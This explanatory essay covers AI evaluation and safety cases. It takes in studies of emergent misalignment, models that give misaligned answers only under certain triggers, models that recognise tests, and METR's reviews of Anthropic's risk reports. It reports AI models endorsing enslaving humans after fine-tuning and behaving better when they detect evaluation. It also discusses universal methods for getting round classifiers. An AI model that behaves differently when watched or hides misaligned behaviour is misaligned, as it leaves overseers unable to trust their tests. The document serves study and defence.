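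In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measured how often 12 models produce extremely long answers, and how often ten of them get stuck repeating themselves. They generated random prompts using a reproducible mathematical recipe. When they changed the recipe, the estimated probabilities changed substantially. As with ordinary programs, these probabilities depend on the inputs as well as the model, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading their figures as rates in real use.

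### Changing the model

In 2025 Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and colleagues fine-tuned several language models on 6,000 examples of a request for code followed by an answer with a security flaw. Nothing in the examples mentioned the flaws. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the models learned to write insecure code, but also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. When asked for philosophical thoughts, one model replied that AI should enslave humans. The researchers named this *emergent misalignment*.

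The fine-tuned GPT-4o, the main model in the study, gave clearly misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting, and about 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions they had chosen in advance. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned either, so the flaws in the code mattered and not just the extra training. Betley's team also found that models fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than models fine-tuned on the flawed code.

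Nobody seems to have predicted this. Betley called it "a totally accidental finding". The team had been studying whether models can describe themselves, and investigated only after the fine-tuned model rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100. A blog post, Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), reports that AI safety experts surveyed in advance failed to predict the result. This evidence is second-hand but fits Betley's account.

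Test results for the original GPT-4o would have been a very poor guide to the fine-tuned version's behaviour. But researchers discovered the problem by asking questions rather than deriving it from a theory, and a few dozen answers are enough to reveal a 20 per cent failure rate.

#### When it happens

Later experiments suggest the effect is less universal than it first seemed. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open models. They trained each on secure code and on insecure code, and did this twice with different random starting points. Only two models became significantly more misaligned from the insecure code both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Across all the models, the correlation between size and the strength of the effect was 0.67. In the affected models, misalignment usually appeared late in training, after they had learned an average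 of 93 per cent of the coding task, so stopping early often avoided it.

A rule about model size that holds for one sort of training data may not hold for another. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 of the models they tried became misaligned on the same test, so it would be a mistake to conclude that models below 200 billion parameters are safe to fine-tune. Harmless training data can have a similar effect. *Position* (2026) reports that models trained to express odd but innocent tastes gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 5.9 per cent of the time.

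A theory of emergent misalignment also has to predict a quantity that researchers do not yet measure consistently. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but this quick cure disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths of the good and bad examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the misalignment rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the rate does not distinguish malice from a general loss of ability.

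#### Predicting it from the original model

Li and colleagues found a measure that predicts quite well which questions a model will answer harmfully after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning each model, they recorded its internal activity on the training examples and on 822 questions from real users. They used these recordings to calculate how far each question lay from the centre of the training examples. After fine-tuning, questions closer to the centre tended to get more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data, where −1 would mean that distance ranked the questions perfectly by harm.

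This result is impressive for a measurement made in advance, but it somewhat overstates how well the method works. The researchers averaged the questions in groups of up to 20, which smooths out much of the variation, and reported the layer of each network that gave the best result, though many other layers gave similar results. The harm ratings came from an AI judge whose scores correlated at only about 0.6 with a human's.

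Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict scores for individual questions, and could explain between 20 and 50 per cent of the variation. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found, in experiments with artificial data, that misalignment spread further from tasks the model had previously learned to do well than from tasks that had been hard for it.

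Li and colleagues also found evidence against an explanation from mechanistic interpretability, that misaligned models share a single internal "direction" of misalignment. Removing the direction found in a model trained on bad medical advice cut that model's misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, but removing from the same model a direction found in one trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3 per cent. If the models shared a direction, both removals should have reduced misalignment. Changing only the format of the examples, by rewriting advice as code or code as advice, cut misalignment by about half on average.

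The theories can now indicate where a particular set of training examples will do the most damage. They are much less able to predict whether a new set will do any damage at all, which a developer usually needs to know first.

#### Misbehaviour that ordinary tests miss

A failure can also depend on both a changed model and a new kind of input. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth of the recipes were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal. The researchers then asked the model eight general questions 100 times each and found no misaligned answers. By the 3/*n* rule, 800 clean answers would put the rate for such questions below about 0.4 per cent. But when they changed "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" to "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7 per cent of the answers were misaligned.

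Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in the training data appeared to prevent emergent misalignment, with rates below 0.4 per cent for GPT-4o and 2.1 per cent for GPT-4.1 on the usual questions. When the researchers asked the models to write their answers as code, the rates rose to between 22 and 43 per cent for mixtures with at least a fifth insecure code. Further training on 10,000 helpful examples did not remove the problem.

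These results show that a standard set of questions can miss misbehaviour, and that a partial theory can help a tester find it. Someone who knew that a model had learned from poisoned fish recipes, and that misbehaviour tends to stay close to the training examples, would have asked about fishing. A developer who did not know about the recipes would have had no particular reason to ask about fishing.

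### Models that recognise a test

Statistical testing assumes that a system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. That assumption is safe for a beam and for most programs, but a language model may detect clues that a conversation is a test. If it then behaves better than usual, the test does not measure its ordinary behaviour, however many questions it contains.

Suppose a model misbehaves in one in a thousand ordinary conversations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99 per cent of tests. If a developer runs 100,000 tests, the model would fail to recognise about 1,000 of them and would be expected to misbehave in about one. The developer would then estimate a rate of one in 100,000, which is a hundred times too low. Running more tests of the same kind would make the developer more confident in the wrong estimate.

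Recent models can usually recognise traditional tests when asked. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of conversations and asked whether each was a test or real use. It correctly classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records from traditional tests, and misclassified only 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests. The tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. In 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of cases in traditional alignment tests, GPT-5.2 also wrote in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation, compared with 0.018 per cent of cases in real use.

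Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that rankings of models by how well they tell tests from real conversations can change depending on which model took part in the real conversations. They also found that a way of asking models whether a conversation is a test can work well with one model but do no better than chance with another.

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which models' compliance differed by more than 1 per cent between the two situations in only five cases out of 25, and another in which openly mentioning a test had little effect on behaviour. The example above, in which recognition prevents all misbehaviour, is therefore an extreme case. But a developer would have to show that a particular model does not behave this way, which ordinary tests cannot do. According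 to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

Testers can respond by making tests more realistic. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 continue real conversations, all three measures of test recognition came within a factor of 2.6 of the level in real use. This works best for ordinary chat. It is harder for a model that edits files and sends messages, because the test must imitate all the systems the model would act on, and impossible for emergencies that have never happened. Researchers can also look inside the network for signs that a model treats tests differently, without relying on its answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that a simple statistical tool could use internal activity to separate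 test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models examined, though this too reveals only recognition, not its effect on behaviour.

### Forecasts on record

Emergent misalignment is easy to explain in hindsight. To find out how much tests and theories of AI models can predict, researchers would need to evaluate them in the same way as engineers' safety claims, by recording forecasts before training or release.

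Williams and colleagues came close to this with GPT-5.4. They registered three hypotheses in advance and fixed their forecasts before looking at the results from real use, although the forecasts used an improvement to the method that they made after the model's release. One hypothesis was that forecasts from their simulation would be more accurate than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as in the previous model, but the results did not support it. The forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds, though not on average. Among the 11 kinds whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they were closer for 8.

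Without that comparison, the forecasts would have looked better than they were. When successive models behave much alike, anyone can predict accurately by assuming no change, so the value of a theory or test becomes clear only when something does change. A fair trial would therefore need to include models with new training methods and new abilities.

A developer could test Jones and colleagues' method in a similar way with little extra work, by publishing the extrapolated line before release and then checking whether the worst queries among a billion real ones fall near it. If they lay far above the line at volumes where the method had worked in the laboratory, the likely cause would be a difference between the test queries and the real ones. If they departed from the line only at much larger volumes, the assumption that the trend stays straight would be in doubt.

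For fine-tuning, Li and colleagues' distance measure is a natural candidate because it uses only information available before training starts. They would have to fix the layer and the formula in advance, and forecast actual rates of misaligned answers as well as the ranking of the questions. The trial should include training data that most people expect to be harmless, so that it can reveal false alarms. Testers could enter forecasts based on the original model, or on the new model's answers to a standard set of questions.

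Cases where the forecasts disagree would be the most informative, as with the model trained on fish recipes. A tester who had seen 800 clean answers would have expected almost no bad answers to questions about a fishing trip, whereas the distance measure should have ranked those questions as the most dangerous. If the measure continued to forecast more accurately on unfamiliar kinds of training data, developers would have a principle-based prediction they could use before changing a model. But if it was more accurate only on data much like the insecure code and bad advice in the published experiments, it would have the same weakness as the tests it was meant to improve on.

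## What a safety case for an AI model would need

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before anyone can compare forecasts with results. Engineers in other industries justify such decisions with a safety case, and a few AI companies have begun to publish something similar. Suppose a company wants to show that a new chatbot, in a particular deployment, will not materially help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack.

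The company first has to define the terms of its claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components of a safety case: an objective, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope within which they hold. The phrase "in this deployment" sets the scope, which should specify who can use the model, how they can access it, which safeguards apply and until what date. "Materially" has to be defined relative to a baseline, presumably what the same person could do using a search engine, textbooks and the models already on sale.

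The objective needs a number, or at least a limit that people can argue about. Buhl and colleagues' example of an unacceptable risk is a chance of one in ten million or more per year of an event that kills at least a thousand people. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) mentions 0.1 per cent over the deployment period. For a one-year deployment, the second limit is ten thousand times as high as the first. Both figures are illustrations, and AI developers have no agreed standard like aviation's one in a billion.

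### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four categories. In an *inability* argument, the developer tries to show that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with no safeguards. In a *control* argument, the developer accepts that the model might be able to cause one, but tries to show that the measures around it prevent this. In a *trustworthiness* argument, the developer tries to show that the model reliably behaves as intended, even though it could cause a catastrophe. In a *deference* argument, the developer relies on the judgement of AI advisers already supported by a trustworthiness argument. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the four in this order as models become more powerful. They graded sixteen specific arguments for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful models, and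 none got full marks on all three.

Buhl and colleagues expect the same progression, and think the later arguments will be much harder to support. If a model fails a task after serious attempts to make it succeed, the failure is fairly direct evidence that it can't do the task. But a trustworthiness argument depends on how a capable model will behave when nobody is testing it, and the model may recognise tests. Buhl and colleagues therefore expect behavioural evidence to weaken, and think safety cases may increasingly need a mechanistic understanding of the model, drawn from its internals or its training. They wrote in 2024 that even developers had no such understanding. Interpretability researchers have learned a lot since, but they still cannot explain a whole large model.

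### Ability, safeguards, users and conditions

An attack with the chatbot's help requires a model that can help, a person who wants to carry out an attack and has the other means to do it, and safeguards that fail to stop that person. The company can argue against any of the three. It must also show that its assumptions about the deployment are correct, because the other arguments depend on them. Anthropic organised its February 2026 analysis of chemical and biological weapons similarly, around a threat model, its models' capabilities and its mitigations.

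To argue that a model lacks the *ability* to help attackers, Clymer and colleagues would start with a red team, a group of people who play the attackers. The red team lists ways to misuse the model and designs *proxy tasks*, which any model able to help with the real misuse could also do. The developer then trains the model on these tasks to bring out any hidden ability. If the model still fails, the test supports only the narrow claim that it could not do these tasks after this much effort. To rule out that the model could help in some other way, the case also needs a theory of what attackers find difficult. The developer must also give reasons to think that the training brings out all of the model's ability, and that outsiders will not soon get more out of the model with better software. Buhl and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for such improvements, such as a year's expected progress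 in prompting and tools, after which the developer must write a new case.

The most serious defeater is that the model may succeed at the tasks. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the documentation for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had probably crossed the company's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use existing kinds of weapons. For such a model, the company can't use the inability argument and has to rely on the rest of the case.

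The main *safeguards* are training the model to refuse dangerous requests and running classifiers, separate programs that detect and block such requests. Testers can attack both. If 3,000 independent attempts all fail, then by the 3/*n* rule an attempt of the same kind probably succeeds less than 0.1 per cent of the time, which is little protection against an attacker who can make thousands of attempts. Companies therefore pay outsiders to look for weaknesses, and some have automated the search. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with its bug bounties, using the same eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons classifiers.

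Such searches help a company close holes but do not show how many are left. To show that, the company would need either a limit that holds for every request or a good reason to think attackers will do no better than the testers did. Clymer and colleagues point out that users may collectively put far more effort into defeating the safeguards than the evaluators did. The worst defeater here is a single method that works for nearly any dangerous question and spreads before the company notices it.

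Arguments about *users* rely more on records than on tests, because nobody can randomly sample people who intend mass murder. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) includes biological misuse among seven kinds of harmful activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report presents notable cases rather than typical ones, so nobody can calculate a rate of misuse from it, and it omits anyone the company failed to detect. A principle would have to explain why people with the intent and the means will stay rare, or why the company will catch them. Biological attacks may have been rare partly because they were difficult, and the model could make them easier, so their past rarity offers limited reassurance.

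The most serious defeater for the claim about users is that they can disguise what they are doing. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Legitimate research can also look alarming. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A company that blocks everything resembling an attack will also block people trying to cure diseases.

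The *conditions* include that every request passes through the safeguards, that nobody has stolen the model's weights, and that nobody outside the company can retrain the model. Staff can check settings and logs, and hire experts to try to break in. The older methods of software engineering can contribute most here, because a claim such as "no request reaches the model without passing through the classifier" is about ordinary software. Engineers could in principle prove it without defining harm.

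The most serious defeater for a safety case is a forgotten exception to a safeguard. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors are probably less likely than strangers to be planning an attack, but a safety case that assumed the classifiers ran on every conversation would still have had a false premise for eleven months. Testing the classifiers would not have revealed the error.

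### Making each step follow

Safety engineers often set out a safety case as claims, arguments and evidence. A *claim* is a statement about the world, such as "the classifier runs on every route to the model". *Evidence* is something like a test result or a log, and an *argument* connects evidence to a claim or one claim to another. The arguments are often loose, so a reader can accept all the evidence and still not know whether the conclusion follows.

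Bloomfield and Rushby developed a stricter method called Assurance 2.0. The developer first builds a positive case in which, as far as possible, each step is deductive and the evidence at the bottom is strong enough to treat as true. Next, people search for defeaters, which are reasons the case might be wrong, and try to resolve them. Finally, the developer lists any remaining doubts and decides whether their risk is acceptable. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a published template for arguing that an AI system cannot help with serious cyberattacks.

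The demand for deduction can expose a gap in an argument that looks complete. Suppose the company argues:

1. Every request to the model passes through the classifier.
2. The classifier blocks every request whose answer would materially help an attacker.
3. Therefore an attacker can get no material help from the model.

The conclusion does not follow, because an attacker might combine fifty answers, none of which would be much help alone. To make the step valid, the company has to add the premise that answers which give no material help separately also give none together. Assurance 2.0 calls such a premise a *side-claim*. This one is doubtful, and once it is stated, a reviewer can ask what supports it.

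Bloomfield and Rushby want side-claims to draw on theories established outside the case, each with its own methods, knowledge and documentation. The engineer with the steel beam can cite the theory of bending without having to defend it for each bridge. AI developers seldom have a theory as good. In a hypothetical example from Barrett and colleagues, a developer has evidence that no new type of cyberattack has ever caused more than a billion dollars of damage within a week of its detection, and wants to conclude that a new AI-assisted attack would not do so either. That conclusion needs a theory of how AI changes attacks. The chatbot company needs a similar theory to get from proxy tasks to real weapons, because it too is arguing about something that has not happened yet.

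Defeaters come in three types. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that a claim is false, as when the model succeeds at a proxy task. An *undermining* defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for instance because the model recognised the test. An *undercutting* defeater casts doubt on the inference from the evidence to the claim, even if the evidence is sound. For example, the model may really have failed every task, but attackers may need help with something the tasks left out. Under Assurance 2.0, if nobody has confirmed or refuted a doubt, the affected claim and every claim that depends on it are "unsupported".

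Some doubts are very hard to resolve in this way. Nobody can test a model for forms of attack that nobody has thought of, so developers may promise to watch for them after release. Barrett and colleagues noticed that this reasoning is circular. If the monitoring is imperfect, Assurance 2.0 requires an assessment of the remaining risk, which the developer cannot make without knowing what the monitoring might miss. The case they examined allowed a week to detect a new cyberattack and take the AI system offline, but a mass-casualty attack might go unnoticed until people had been killed or injured.

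### How doubts add up

Barrett and colleagues also tried to quantify the confidence that a case deserves. They divided the claim about the week into three parts: monitoring detects the attack within a day, staff revise the safety case within five days, and the system goes offline within another day. They gave the evidence for these parts illustrative probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. Multiplying these by the probabilities for four side-claims gave about 0.2. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts without assuming that they are independent, gave zero.

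To reach 95 per cent for this fragment, each of the seven components would need a probability of about 99.3 per cent, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. A full case has many more components, and with a hundred, each would need 99.95 per cent. Barrett and colleagues doubted that anyone could reach even 99.3 per cent for claims about future events.

The method also usually lowers the calculated confidence when a careful author divides one claim into five smaller ones and is honest about each, even though the case has improved. Assurance 2.0 allows assessors to adjust for this by hand, which Barrett and colleagues considered subjective. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves attach little significance to the absolute numbers, and recommend using them to compare versions of an argument or find its weakest part. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative opinion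 of numerical methods and one had a positive opinion.

These calculations apply when every claim in a safety case has to be true. The mass-casualty claim is partly different, because limits on the model's ability, its safeguards and its users are separate barriers, and only one has to hold. Suppose the company is 90 per cent sure that each barrier will hold. If its doubts are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a thousand. That equals the 0.1 per cent that Clymer and colleagues mention, but is far higher than one in ten million. A model that has crossed the ability threshold has only two barriers left, so the chance rises to one in a hundred.

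The doubts are unlikely to be independent anyway. The same red team may have designed both the proxy tasks and the examples used to train the classifier. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that it overlooked some form of attack, so that the first two barriers fail together. The chance that all three fail is then about three in a thousand, and two-thirds of it comes from the oversight. The program versions in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed together for a similar reason. To get real benefit from several barriers, the company should have different people design and test them, and base them on different kinds of evidence.

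### Cases written after the fact

Safety engineers have objected to the way AI researchers use safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain that most published examples justify a finished model. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in testing. In their view, developers should therefore start a safety case before the system exists, use it to guide the design, and keep using it until the system is retired. They add that AI researchers justify safety cases by citing their use in aviation and nuclear power, and that this justification fails if the researchers leave out the methods those industries rely on.

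Feakins and colleagues sketch how a developer could deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. A model learns about such weapons from its training text, which is too large for anyone to remove every dangerous passage, so the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Because this training is imperfect, the developer adds another safeguard, such as training the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk then does so, and the developer documents each decision.

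For the chatbot, this approach would provide evidence that tests on a finished model cannot. If the company removed most of the dangerous biology from the training text, it would have a reason to expect the model to fail the proxy tasks, and the failures would then confirm a prediction. Two pieces of evidence that could go wrong for different reasons support a claim better than two of the same kind. (The evidence would still be incomplete, because an attacker could give the model the missing documents.)

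Buhl and colleagues had already accepted much of this criticism in 2024. They recommended that developers sketch the argument during development, use it to choose safeguards such as data filtering, and update the case after release. Clymer and colleagues deliberately covered only deployment decisions, though they thought their framework could be adapted to training decisions. The criticism therefore applies more to the safety cases sketched so far than to the idea of a safety case.

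The comparison with aircraft also has a weakness, because an aircraft designer can calculate what a thicker wing spar will do, whereas nobody can derive a model's behaviour from the choices made in training it. A developer could make and record sensible decisions at every stage and still not know how much risk remained. The sketch by Feakins and colleagues includes each safeguard because the previous one is imperfect, but it does not show how imperfect the last one is.

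### Whether writing a case distorts judgement

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has a more basic objection. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they harm people's reasoning, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead. Someone whose job is to show that a model is safe may choose tests it is likely to pass. Engineers have long worried about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that only confirms what everyone had already decided.

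Barrett and colleagues agree that writing a safety case is an example of motivated reasoning. They propose that the developer's team make the strongest argument it can while other people, including outsiders, look for flaws in it, much as a prosecutor opposes a defence lawyer. As an example, they cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch. One participant thought the reviewers found it partly because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. Clymer and colleagues similarly suggest that regulators examine a "risk case" alongside each safety case, but Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

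Feakins and colleagues think that Greenblatt's complaint describes a badly done safety case, since a good one collects evidence about risk throughout development. That is true, but it doesn't remove the developer's motive. The courtroom comparison holds only if both sides can see the evidence and neither employs the judge. An AI company usually decides what its reviewers may see, and sometimes what they may publish.

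*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives another reason to put evidence first. Ajeya Cotra works with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, but wrote in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that companies' claims about the risk of people losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. In Cotra's view, outside investigators should therefore spend less effort on checking structured safety cases and more on producing evidence, which they should publish in enough detail for other scientists to reach their own conclusions.

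This is good advice for a young science, but a company about to release a model still has to decide whether the evidence is sufficient. Somebody will make an argument for that decision even if nobody writes it down, and a written argument at least gives critics something definite to attack. Greenblatt's objection is strongest against asking a company to *prove* safety when the methods for doing so do not exist, because people under that pressure will tend to produce a document that looks like a proof anyway.

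### METR's review of Anthropic

The nearest thing to a published safety case for an AI model is a series of reports by Anthropic. According to *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, the first report, from 2025, was also the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers several dangers. One section concerns misalignment, here the risk that the company's models cause a catastrophe by acting against its intentions. The worked example concerns a different danger, an attack by a person misusing the model, but the section's argument has a similar form.

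Anthropic divided its argument into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected. The company bases this claim about misalignment partly on its experience with earlier models and partly on tests. Other claims concern measures that would limit the damage, and the seventh is that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. Assurance 2.0 would require a premise like the seventh, because the other claims can't support a conclusion about the total risk without it. The section also includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, which is a small step towards deference. Anthropic concluded that the risk was low, after calling it very low in February.

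In METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and on the training meant to align the models. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

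Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR therefore accepted Anthropic's conclusion but did not accept that the report had established it. Its confidence came mostly from what Clymer and colleagues call inability, the argument they expect to fail first as models improve. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also agreed that the risk was low and cited the limited capabilities of the model, then Claude Opus 4.

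This support appears to be weakening. Anthropic also assesses the risk that its models will automate research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which reviewers had much more access, covered the August report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that such capabilities are also getting harder to measure, so a company that relies on its models' inability has to estimate a shrinking margin with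 decreasing precision.

In biology, the company in the worked example may have no margin left. If its chatbot is as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, its safety case rests on safeguards that testers have attacked but nobody can show to be complete, on incomplete knowledge of the users, and on conditions the company has to check continually. This might justify judging the risk to be low, but it could not justify a figure like one in ten million per year. The table lists the kinds of premise that could strengthen such a case.

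| Kind of premise | What it would have to establish for the chatbot | Whether it is available now |
|---|---|---|
| Limited ability | The model cannot give material help, even after attackers adapt it | For weaker models, with some doubt about hidden ability. Probably not in biology for some of the strongest |
| Test results and experience in use | Dangerous answers are rarer than the agreed limit, and future use will resemble past use | For common misbehaviour by ordinary users. Not for very rare catastrophes or attackers who adapt |
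| Effective safeguards | No attacker gets through before the company can react | Partly. Testers find and close holes but cannot count those that remain |
| Proof about the surrounding software | Every request passes through the safeguards, on every route | The methods exist, but applying them to a large service that keeps changing is a lot of work |
| Knowledge of users | People with the intent and the means are rare, or the company will detect them | Only weakly, from the cases that companies happen to catch |
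| Record of design decisions | Choices such as data filtering reduced the danger by a known amount | Developers can keep the record now, but have to measure the effect by testing |
| Model of the world | Which combinations of answers would make an attack possible | No |
| Law of training | How a planned model's dangerous abilities and behaviour will turn out | No. Present laws forecast average error well and some abilities roughly |
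| Explanation of the network | The model lacks the dangerous knowledge, or will never reveal it | No. Researchers can sometimes show the opposite |
| High probability that the model has no critical fault | Why the model's design should work in all circumstances | No, because nobody can yet give such an explanation for a learned component |
| Judgement of AI advisers | The advisers are honest and at least as reliable as human experts | No. Developers would first need a sound trustworthiness argument for the advisers |
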